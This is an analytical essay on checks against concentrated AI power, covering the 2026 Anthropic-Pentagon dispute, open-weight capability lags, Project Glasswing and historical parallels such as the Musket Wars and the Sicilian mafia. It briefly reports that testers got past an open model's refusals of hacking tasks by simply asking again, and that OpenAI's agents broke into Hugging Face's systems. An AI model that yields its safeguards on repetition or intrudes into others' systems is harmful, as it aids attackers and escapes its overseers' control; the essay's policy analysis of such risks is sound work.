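In 2026, the United States tested whether existing institutions could deal with an advanced AI company. The country has a powerful executive, independent courts and several competing AI developers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

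The facts come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

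Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier if it wanted to.

The department held that a supplier should not limit what the armed forces may lawfully do. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In a democracy, there are good reasons for elected leaders, rather than company executives, to control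 the army.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he said, the department would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The department would thus be treating Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

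At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military. Some agencies cut off access immediately. The department made the designation formal on 3 March, but the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

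### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Later that month, Judge Lin temporarily blocked one designation and the wider federal ban, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, left the other designation in force. Its judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

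The courts then reached opposite results:

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Relevant risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Sabotage or other manipulation, even without malice |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because contract negotiations failed |
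| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had given it no proper chance to respond. She rejected the fear that the company could interfere with an operation. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see its prompts, alter it or shut it down. The department also tests every new model and decides when to use it. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending its claim that Anthropic could interfere during operations, and it conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

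The majority of the D.C. Circuit panel thought the risk could arise earlier, when Anthropic trained a model. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it was enough for them that the company trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. They had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions", but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

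The difference in wording between the two laws explains part of the disagreement, but not why the courts saw the government's motive so differently. Lin seems to have the better evidence on motive. The memorandum that justified the designation included a complaint that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and officials later discussed using the company's new Mythos model in sensitive work. But the memorandum also included objections to the contract terms. Lin agreed that the department may choose any supplier it likes, so the dispute was about whether it could do more than stop buying from Anthropic.

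The ruling in Washington could affect many other firms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also criticised the decision in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying that it increases uncertainty for contractors.

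On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, saying that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and such petitions usually fail.

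The courts were much slower than the executive. Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours, but Lin's first order took about a month and her final judgment took six months. The Washington designation stayed in force for the almost seven months that judges there took to decide. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if left in place, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A company with less money or fewer other customers might have given in before any judge ruled.

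### The order of 12 June

The government showed its power over Anthropic again in June. On the 12th, an export-control order barred foreign nationals from using two of the company's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Blocking only foreign nationals would have been hard to do immediately, since an online service usually doesn't know its users' citizenship. The government lifted the restrictions around 1 July.

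Fortune reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The same month, the president ordered a voluntary programme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks.

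Critics said the June order lacked a fair, rule-based process. Under such a process, developers would know in advance which capabilities lead to restrictions, and could dispute the government's findings before someone independent. Without one, a company can't know whether officials stopped its model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. It was hard not to suspect dislike in this case, since the president had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" less than four months earlier.

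In an emergency, a US federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. If the government argued that an AI model was too dangerous to wait for a hearing, an emergency order against the model could work the same way. The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted about 19 days, so under that rule the government would have had to justify them to a judge before they ended.

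### The White House Accord and state laws

By autumn, the government was relying on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire external auditors and have an independent committee of the board review the results. Trump called this "self-policing" and said the accord was "morally binding". Baker Botts notes that it has no formal means of enforcement and does not appear to apply to the rest of the industry.

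Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as participants. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance.

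Under the accord, each company hires its own auditors, so an auditor that finds serious problems might lose the contract. Madison, who wanted judges' pay kept out of the legislature's hands, would probably have doubted the auditors' independence. The board committee could protect an auditor, but the committee is also part of the company. An outside body could make the arrangement much stronger by choosing the auditors and receiving their reports, even if the companies still paid them.

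Some federal agencies have stronger tools. The FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents. But Ferguson, who leads the FTC, is also a vice chair of the new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Someone with both jobs may find it difficult to do anything that would slow a leading American company.

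States can make some of the accord's promises legally binding. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law, and Illinois has an audit law. A company can drop a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient, but it has to persuade a legislature or a court to get out of one required by law.

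State laws also fit Madison's "double security", because a president cannot repeal them. A state can fine a developer that does business there, but it cannot control how the armed forces use AI, and Congress can override its laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Power over a company and checks on power

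The events of 2026 are good evidence against an early power vacuum in the United States. Anthropic had some of the most capable AI in the world, yet it disabled two of its models when the government objected to them, and it fought the supply-chain designation in court. Its staff, offices, bank accounts and many of its customers were within the government's reach. The government would have found it much harder to stop a foreign company, or an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Hammond may still be right that the state will weaken later.

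A state's power to stop a company doesn't mean that anyone can check the state. Lin did check it when she ruled against the government. The D.C. Circuit could have done the same but found no violation, and a court can be a check even when it sides with the government. However, nobody outside the executive had to approve the original measures, and much of the six-month phase-out had passed by the time the courts reached their final decisions.

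It is less clear whether Anthropic's restrictions were a check. They might have stopped the military from using Claude to watch Americans. But no voter chose Anthropic, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The military could also buy from other companies. Competition among suppliers keeps a government from depending on any one of them, but it also means one supplier's refusal cannot restrain the government for long.

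Any lasting limit on military surveillance would therefore have to come from the law, and a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes protects people no better than the law does. A defence bill before Congress in July would have barred the government from labelling a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The bill would have protected a company that refused to help with surveillance, but the Department of War could still have asked a more willing one.

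## How fast a new power spreads, and who is unprotected until it does

Anthropic could ask judges for help when the government acted against it, but it had to wait months for final rulings. Rivals of a new power also have to wait, because they can't balance it until they have bought, copied or invented the technology. Supporters of an early balance expect rivals to catch up in time, while people who think one power must come first expect them to fail. Who is right depends on how long that takes and how much the first holders of the technology can do before then.

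### The Musket Wars

In the early nineteenth century, Māori in New Zealand began buying muskets from Sydney merchants. Between about 1806 and 1845, they fought one another in as many as 3,000 battles and raids, now known as the Musket Wars.

The first muskets gave their owners little advantage. In 1807, the northern Māori tribe Ngāpuhi took some to a battle at Moremonui but lost because they could not reload fast enough. Their opponents, Ngāti Whātua, had only traditional hand weapons. But soon afterwards a Ngāpuhi clan suffered heavy losses when it attacked a group that had muskets, even though the clan outnumbered its enemy ten to one.

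In 1818 the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika used muskets he had collected to raid the Bay of Plenty, where people still fought with wood and stone. He put his captives to work growing flax and potatoes, which he traded for more muskets. In 1821, on his way home from England, he exchanged the gifts he had received there for another 300 to 500. By the end of 1823 he had defeated tribes around Auckland, Thames, Waikato and Rotorua. Each victory helped him get more muskets for the next, so his lead grew. Missionaries refused to sell guns or powder, but other traders sold them.

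Estimates of the deaths range from 20,000 to 40,000. If the Māori population was about 100,000 at the start of the century, as one common estimate has it, the deaths equalled between a fifth and two fifths of it, though they were spread over four decades. The victors also enslaved or drove away about 30,000 people.

A common explanation is that the fighting eased once most tribes had muskets, because raiders could no longer expect an easy victory. Tribes also redesigned their fortified villages to withstand gunfire. But the violence peaked in 1832 and 1833, when it had already reached almost every part of the country. If a balance of arms did bring peace, it took about fifteen years from Hongi's first great raids, and the arms race that produced it was very deadly. Other things had changed too. Some of the weaker groups had fled or no longer existed, and in 1840 Britain took over the government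 of New Zealand.

The historian Angela Ballara doubts that "musket wars" is the right name. She argues that Māori were fighting as their customs had long required, and that guns only made a familiar kind of war more destructive. The battle of Hingakaka in 1807 supports her argument, since an estimated 16,000 warriors fought in it without muskets. Another historian, James Belich, has suggested the name "Potato Wars", because women and slaves could grow the new crop while men went raiding for up to a year. Both historians help to explain why people fought and how they could campaign for so long. But every tribe had customary reasons for revenge, so custom doesn't explain why Ngāpuhi won so often in the 1820s.

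Even when the armed tribes were more evenly matched, people outside the gun trade had no protection. In 1835, members of Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, who had lost their land in the wars, seized a ship and sailed with muskets to the remote Chatham Islands. The Moriori who lived there had no muskets, and their long-standing law forbade killing. The invaders killed up to 300 of them and enslaved about 1,700.

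### Guns and captives in West Africa

Hongi's captives grew the crops that paid for his muskets, whereas in West Africa European merchants bought the captives themselves. *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (Whatley, 2017) cites an estimate that firearm sales to Africa rose from 20,000 a year in the 1680s to 200,000 a year in the 1780s.

Historians have long suspected that the gun trade and the slave trade increased each other, in what is called the *gun-slave cycle*. A ruler with muskets could take more captives and sell them for more muskets. His neighbours then needed muskets to defend themselves, but captives were the only thing in great demand that they could export, so even a ruler who hated the slave trade had a reason to join it.

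Whatley tested it using annual British records from 1699 to 1807, which list the number of people British traders bought, the value of the goods exchanged for them, and the value of the gunpowder shipped to Africa. He used gunpowder because the records don't list guns separately, and because a gun is useless without it. Purchases of captives and shipments of powder rose together, with a correlation of 0.80, but both might have grown because trade was growing.

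He therefore estimated the normal long-run relationship between the three series and looked at what happened after years with unusually large powder shipments. Slave exports tended to rise the next year. When slave exports rose, powder shipments grew for another two or three years.

The evidence that captives attracted powder is stronger than the evidence that powder produced captives. If powder had no effect, the basic model would still show a link from powder to captives at least as strong as the one found about one time in five. Some British powder probably helped to capture people whom French or Portuguese ships bought, which would make an effect harder to detect. When Whatley gave more weight to years in which British traders dominated their main ports, the chance fell to about one in nineteen, slightly above the usual cutoff of one in twenty.

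He also repeated the test with 17 other kinds of goods in place of gunpowder. Most showed no clear link of this kind, but glass, some textiles, miscellaneous manufactures and wrought iron did. The wrought iron may have included guns. He then ran a check based on peace in Europe, which left British powder makers with spare capacity and let them sell cheaply to Africa for reasons unrelated to African politics. This gave an effect of similar size, although spare capacity predicts the shipments less well than economists usually want for such a test.

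Whatley writes that a 1 per cent increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50 per cent over five years. Because his model uses logarithms, he probably means 0.5 per cent, which also fits his other estimates. On that reading, 10 per cent more gunpowder led to about 5 per cent more captives. That would still be a large effect in a trade that carried more than 13 million people across the Atlantic.

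Some historians think the cycle is too simple an explanation. John Thornton argues that African states bought more guns because they were building larger armies for reasons of their own. Guns also helped people defend walled towns, so more guns did not necessarily mean more captives. Whatley's results are compatible with Thornton's view, since slave exports attracted gunpowder and gunpowder also increased slave exports.

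Guns spread through West Africa for more than a century without bringing the kind of peace that may have followed their spread in New Zealand. One likely reason is that overseas buyers kept paying for captives. Another is that West Africans seem not to have made their own guns. Whatley found no evidence of firearms production in the region in the eighteenth century. Each state therefore depended on imports, and a state that stopped selling people might also lose its means of defence. A balance of power is fragile if all the parties rely on an outside supplier who profits from the fighting.

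### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later it used one to destroy Hiroshima, and three days after that it used another on Nagasaki. The two bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. Japan had no such weapon and no defence against it. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. During the rest of that period, the United States did not use the bomb in war again or try to conquer the Soviet Union, its main rival.

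The United States' nuclear lead was smaller than it looked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg has shown that the country had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. About 30 of its aircraft could carry them. In May 1949, an American military committee studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but it did not expect surrender, and it thought Soviet troops could still advance into Western Europe. Meanwhile, the United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, too few to occupy the Soviet Union. The bomb did not deter Soviet leaders from blockading West Berlin in June 1948.

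Politics probably mattered as well. Americans were tired of war, their president had to win elections, and their European allies would have suffered most from a Soviet counterattack. A few people did want to exploit the lead. After the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening it with war to make it accept such control. American intelligence also overestimated how long the monopoly would last, judging in July 1949 that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. In Powell's model, a side that is about to lose its advantage may attack while it can, but leaders who think they have four more years feel less pressure to decide.

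One case cannot show which of these reasons mattered most, so it would be rash to expect the same restraint from every future leader. The case does show that a lead has to last long enough to exploit. Hongi could win a raid in a single season, and he had more than ten years. The United States had four years, but conquering the Soviet Union would have taken far more bombs, aircraft and soldiers than the Americans had. A country with a lead of a few months in AI might have too little time to build the weapons and forces needed to rule the world, especially if its rivals reacted, though it would have plenty of time for cyberattacks.

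### How far behind open-weight models are

The spread of AI is easier to measure than the spread of muskets, because researchers can give the same tests to models from different dates. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, so the time these models take to match the best closed ones shows roughly how long the leading developers keep an ability to themselves.

In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models had been an average of four months behind the leading model since January. It combined many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag had been three months between 2023 and October 2025.

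These numbers are probably too low. If the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one, Epoch's estimate rises from four months to six. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch also found an average difference in scores of 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI more than eight months apart.

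yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found a similar problem with another index. In June, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had already reached 60. "3.4 months behind" describes how recently the leaders were at the same level, and says little about how far they have gone since.

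Some abilities, such as hacking, matter more than others to the balance of power. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack on a well-protected company would be harder.

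Newer estimates are at the long end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities as of 16 October. In September, open models were about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The methods differ too much to show that the gap has grown, but the October figure is a reason to doubt that it is closing quickly.

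### What a head start is worth

A lag of a few months can be trivial or decisive, depending on how fast the leaders are improving. If capability doubles every *T* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as its followers.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | Leader's advantage with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 1.5 times |
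| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

Real figures for hacking fall near the middle of the table. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research measured the difficulty of cyber tasks by how long they take a human, and found that the length models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were about 5.7 months behind the leaders, which could therefore handle tasks roughly twice as long. That doesn't make the leaders twice as powerful, since a six-hour task may be worth much more than two three-hour tasks, or no more.

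The earlier arithmetic about coalitions shows when such a lead would prevent a balance. Suppose one company has 30 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and everyone else has the other 70 per cent. Suppose also that an actor's power is its computing power multiplied by the capability of its models, and that attack and defence are equal. If everyone's models are equally good, the others can match the company by working together with 43 per cent effectiveness. If the company's models are 1.26 times as capable as theirs, they need 54 per cent, and if its models are twice as capable, they need 86 per cent. If its models are 16 times as capable, even perfect cooperation isn't enough.

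With a four-month lag, the others in this example can no longer match the company once capability doubles faster than about every 3.3 months, even if they copy as quickly as before. The model is crude, but it shows why people who want a balance of power worry about AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI could shorten the doubling time for everyone, and it could also lengthen the lag if the leader kept its best research systems for itself.

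### Models without computers

In the example, a follower could download a model as good as the leader's and still have much less power, because it would have fewer computers to run it on. With more computing power, an owner can run more copies of a model and have each copy work longer on a problem. In the Lyptus tests, the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks of 3.1 hours when it could process two million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and tasks of 10.5 hours when it could process ten million. On the trend Lyptus found, ordinary progress would take about ten months to produce the same improvement. Someone with an older model and a lot of computing power might therefore outperform someone with a newer model and very little computing power.

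The cost of running AI matters less to a person who wants to carry out a single attack. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. The closed models used for comparison cost about $85 per attempt. A criminal group could afford hundreds of attempts with any of these models. But running an AI workforce for a whole government, or competing with the largest companies in AI research, would take computing power that most countries don't have.

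Open models may spread the power to do harm faster than the power to resist a dominant state or company. This weakens the case for publishing models to create a balance of power, but doesn't refute it, because a small country doesn't have to match the leader everywhere. It might need only enough capable AI to protect its own power grid and hospitals, and no foreign supplier can switch off an open model.

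### Defenders first

A short lag helps rivals catch up with the leader, but it also gives criminals dangerous abilities sooner. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. When it ends, they will face similar abilities in models whose safeguards anyone can remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Anthropic tried to use this window with Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Epoch AI later put it about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of cyber tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was concerned about the risk of more large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks. The company gave the model to chosen defenders instead of releasing it to the public.

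Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Seven were large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom) and two were security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and $4 million for groups working on open-source security. In June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations after several weeks of working with its partners, open-source maintainers and the American government.

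All eleven named partners are based in the United States, and none is a government, a hospital or a water company. Most are large firms that already employed many security experts. Even after June, only about 200 organisations had access. A bank in Nairobi or a ministry in Jakarta would have had to join the programme or wait.

### The case for choosing

Anthropic argued that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that defenders needed to act first. Its choice of partners makes more sense given how many people use the software they maintain. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never heard of Glasswing. A hospital with two technicians probably gains more from a safer operating system than from permission to use a powerful model. Giving everyone the model at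 once would have helped attackers as much as anyone, before most of the repairs existed.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. People were now finding flaws faster than they could check, report and fix them. By comparison, Epoch AI's highest monthly count of publicly disclosed serious flaws before Mythos was about 490. The two counts may not cover the same software, and part of the later rise in disclosures may come from greater interest in looking for flaws. Still, many people will be running software with known but unrepaired flaws for some time.

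A repair can at first put some users in more danger. Open-source projects often publish a correction to their code before they send users the update, and an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such corrections to the Firefox browser into working attacks, for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Even careful users could not have installed the updates yet. The project could reduce this danger by keeping corrections secret until the update is ready, or by sending updates out faster.

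Shared repairs also don't protect software that only one organisation uses. JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview to examine its own systems, while a bank outside the programme had to look for flaws with weaker tools. A partner could also use the model to find flaws to attack in other organisations' software. A foreign government might reasonably worry about a private American company knowing the weaknesses of software the government depends on, and would worry more if American intelligence agencies could learn of them too. Anthropic's announcements give no sign that a partner misused the model, but outsiders can't easily check.

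### Objections from outside

Some of the strongest criticism of closed access comes from people who work with open models. Hugging Face hosts many of these models and was not one of the named launch partners. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

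Hugging Face is a technology company whose staff could use an open model during an attack. Most hospitals could not, so publishing a powerful model would protect them much less. But restricting the model to a chosen group excludes capable defenders and makes the group's members dependent on the developer's continued goodwill. Foreign organisations also depend on the American government, whose order against foreign access led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide in June.

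Selective access also lasts only until someone else releases a similar model. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to paying customers on 23 April, just over two weeks after Glasswing began. AISI found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Defenders outside Glasswing could therefore soon buy a strong model, subject to OpenAI's safeguards.

Nobody can be sure how long the defenders' advantage over open models lasts. If an open model took the usual 6 to 7 months to match Mythos Preview, the head start ended in October or November 2026. If open models instead keep to their previous trend, they would also have to make up Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over that trend, and would not catch up until about the middle of 2027. AISI warns that its results for earlier models do not predict whether open developers will match the recent jumps.

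Because so many flaws already existed, helping the maintainers of common software first was probably better than releasing the model to everyone or keeping it from everyone. The choice of further partners is harder to defend if it favours organisations that are rich, American or already customers. Anthropic could let an outside body choose some of these partners according to how many people would be harmed if their systems failed. It could also pay experts to examine systems for hospitals and small governments, which would then benefit without needing access to the model. Organisations left out still have to protect themselves with older tools or find someone else willing to do it.

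## When organised crime and armed groups take over protection

If the police ignore a shopkeeper, criminals may be the only people who offer to protect her. They may settle her disputes faster than a court would, but they may also be the people she most needs protection from. How she fares depends on why they protect her and what they do if that reason disappears.

### Protection as a business

A protection racket charges people for safety, often from a danger that the racketeer himself poses. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argued that European states began by doing much the same, and called war making and state making "quintessential protection rackets with the advantage of legitimacy". A king needed money to fight his rivals, so he taxed people. To keep collecting taxes, he had to protect the taxpayers from other armed men and defeat anyone at home who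 resisted him. Tilly limited the claim to Europe in the past few centuries, and did not mean that every general or statesman is a thief.

Gambetta (1993), in *Sicilian Mafia*, instead compares the mafia to a firm. He describes it as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection where people have little reason to trust one another. For example, a farmer who sells a cow on credit might pay a mafioso to make sure the buyer pays. In a passage quoted in Mises Daily, Gambetta writes that the mafia "has not citizens but at best clients". He points out that the price of protection depends on the customer's wealth and the mafioso's whims, and that nobody can hold the mafioso to account.

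The difference matters most to people who can't pay for protection. A king in Tilly's account has some reason to protect a poor peasant, who pays a little tax and might pay more next year. A mafioso owes the peasant nothing, and a landowner may hire him to keep the peasant down.

### Sicily

In the nineteenth century, the Sicilian countryside had many bandits and few reliable police. Bandiera, an economist, used police reports and parliamentary inquiries to describe how the mafia guarded land there. The division of the great feudal estates helped to create the market for protection. The men who had served in the lords' private armies had to find other work, and there were many more landowners who needed guarding.

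*Private States and the Enforcement of Property Rights* argues that each landowner who bought protection made his neighbours less safe, because thieves moved on to unguarded land. In the paper's model, every landowner has an incentive to buy protection, even if landowners as a class end up worse off.

Suppose thieves make ten raids a year on ten farms, each raid costs the victim 10, and the thieves always choose unguarded farms. Without guards, each farm loses 10 a year. A mafioso who offers protection for 9 will soon have all ten farmers as customers. He can then raise the price to 30, and no farmer will dare to cancel alone, because the one unguarded farm would suffer all ten raids and lose 100. The farmers now pay three times what the thieves used to take. They could all cancel together, but each would have to trust the others not to buy protection again.

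If one person owned all ten farms, he would pay at most 100 to guard them, or 10 per farm. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit Bandiera's prediction that the mafia earns more where land is more fragmented.

The mafia also tended to take hold where there was something valuable to steal. Lemons were very profitable in the late nineteenth century, and data from a parliamentary inquiry of the 1880s show that the mafia was mostly active in towns that grew a lot of citrus fruit.

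Landowners wanted protection from organised peasants as well as from bandits. *Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2020) studies the Peasant Fasci, socialist organisations that spread through Sicily after a severe drought in 1893. Landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to the Mafia to resist the peasants' demands. But the Fasci and the Mafia might have appeared in the same places for some other reason, such as rich farmland. The study therefore uses rainfall data, since areas hit harder by the drought were more likely to have Fasci. Using only the differences in Fasci presence linked to the drought, it estimates that the Fasci were one cause of the Mafia's spread by 1900.

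The method works only if the drought affected the Mafia solely through the peasant movement. If hungry people also stole more, landowners might have hired guards even without the Fasci, and the estimate would be too high.

The consequences lasted much longer than the drought. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the Mafia greatly reduced literacy and the supply of various public goods in the 1910s and 1920s. From the 1960s to the 1980s, most of the effects were weaker and often hard to distinguish from chance, but the Mafia still seriously damaged political competition. In a summary on VoxEU, the economists suggest that groups like the Mafia partly filled the void left by weak states and may then have helped keep them weak. If so, people who lose the state's protection for a few years during a transition may not get it back when the transition ends.

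Russia had a similar gap in the 1990s, when many people became private owners before the country had courts they could rely on. *From Wild West to the Godfather* groups Russian gangs with the Sicilian Mafia and the Japanese Yakuza as coalitions of enforcers that arise where the state enforces property rights poorly.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Since the 1990s, the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo has not directly controlled large parts of the country's east. Militias, foreign-backed groups and members of the Congolese army have all run protection rackets there. For *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) assembled yearly data on armed groups in 650 places since 1995 to find out when such groups stop raiding and settle down to tax people, as Olson's stationary bandit does.

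He used two price rises that nobody in Congo had caused. In early 2000, Sony announced a new games console, the PlayStation II, which needed the mineral coltan. Speculation pushed the price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for somewhere safe to put their money. Both minerals became much more valuable, but armed groups responded differently:

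| | Coltan | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Bulky and hard to hide | Tiny and easy to hide |
| Where armed groups settled | At the mines | In the villages where miners' families spent the money |
| How they raised revenue | Charges on the mineral as it left the mine | Work permits, poll taxes and market taxes |
| What happened to their village administrations | They dismantled them | They built them up, including a system of justice |

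Armed groups governed more when wealth was harder to see. A group at a coltan mine could count the sacks and tax them. Gold was too easy to hide, so a group that wanted a share had to tax people instead, which required knowing who lived in each village and what they bought.

Some armed groups built elaborate administrations. In September 2017, a Congolese group called the NDC-R had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages, or about 16 adults for each member. It held a census in every village, issued tokens to people who had paid their monthly tax, and kept a monopoly on selling beer, liquor and cigarettes. It charged businesses 10 per cent of their turnover, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese state's. It had its own logo and anthem, and its courts punished theft, sexual offences, espionage and tax evasion.

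Sánchez de la Sierra also looked at whether residents gained, using their possessions, the number of weddings they held and migration in and out. They gained when the group in charge was a local militia or part of the Congolese army, but not when it came from outside. To separate cause from effect, he used the timing of a major peace agreement that removed some groups and not others. The difference between groups is hard to explain by self-interest alone, because an outside group could tax the same villages and had the same reason to let them prosper. Local militias may have cared more about the residents, or residents may have had more ways to put pressure on people they knew.

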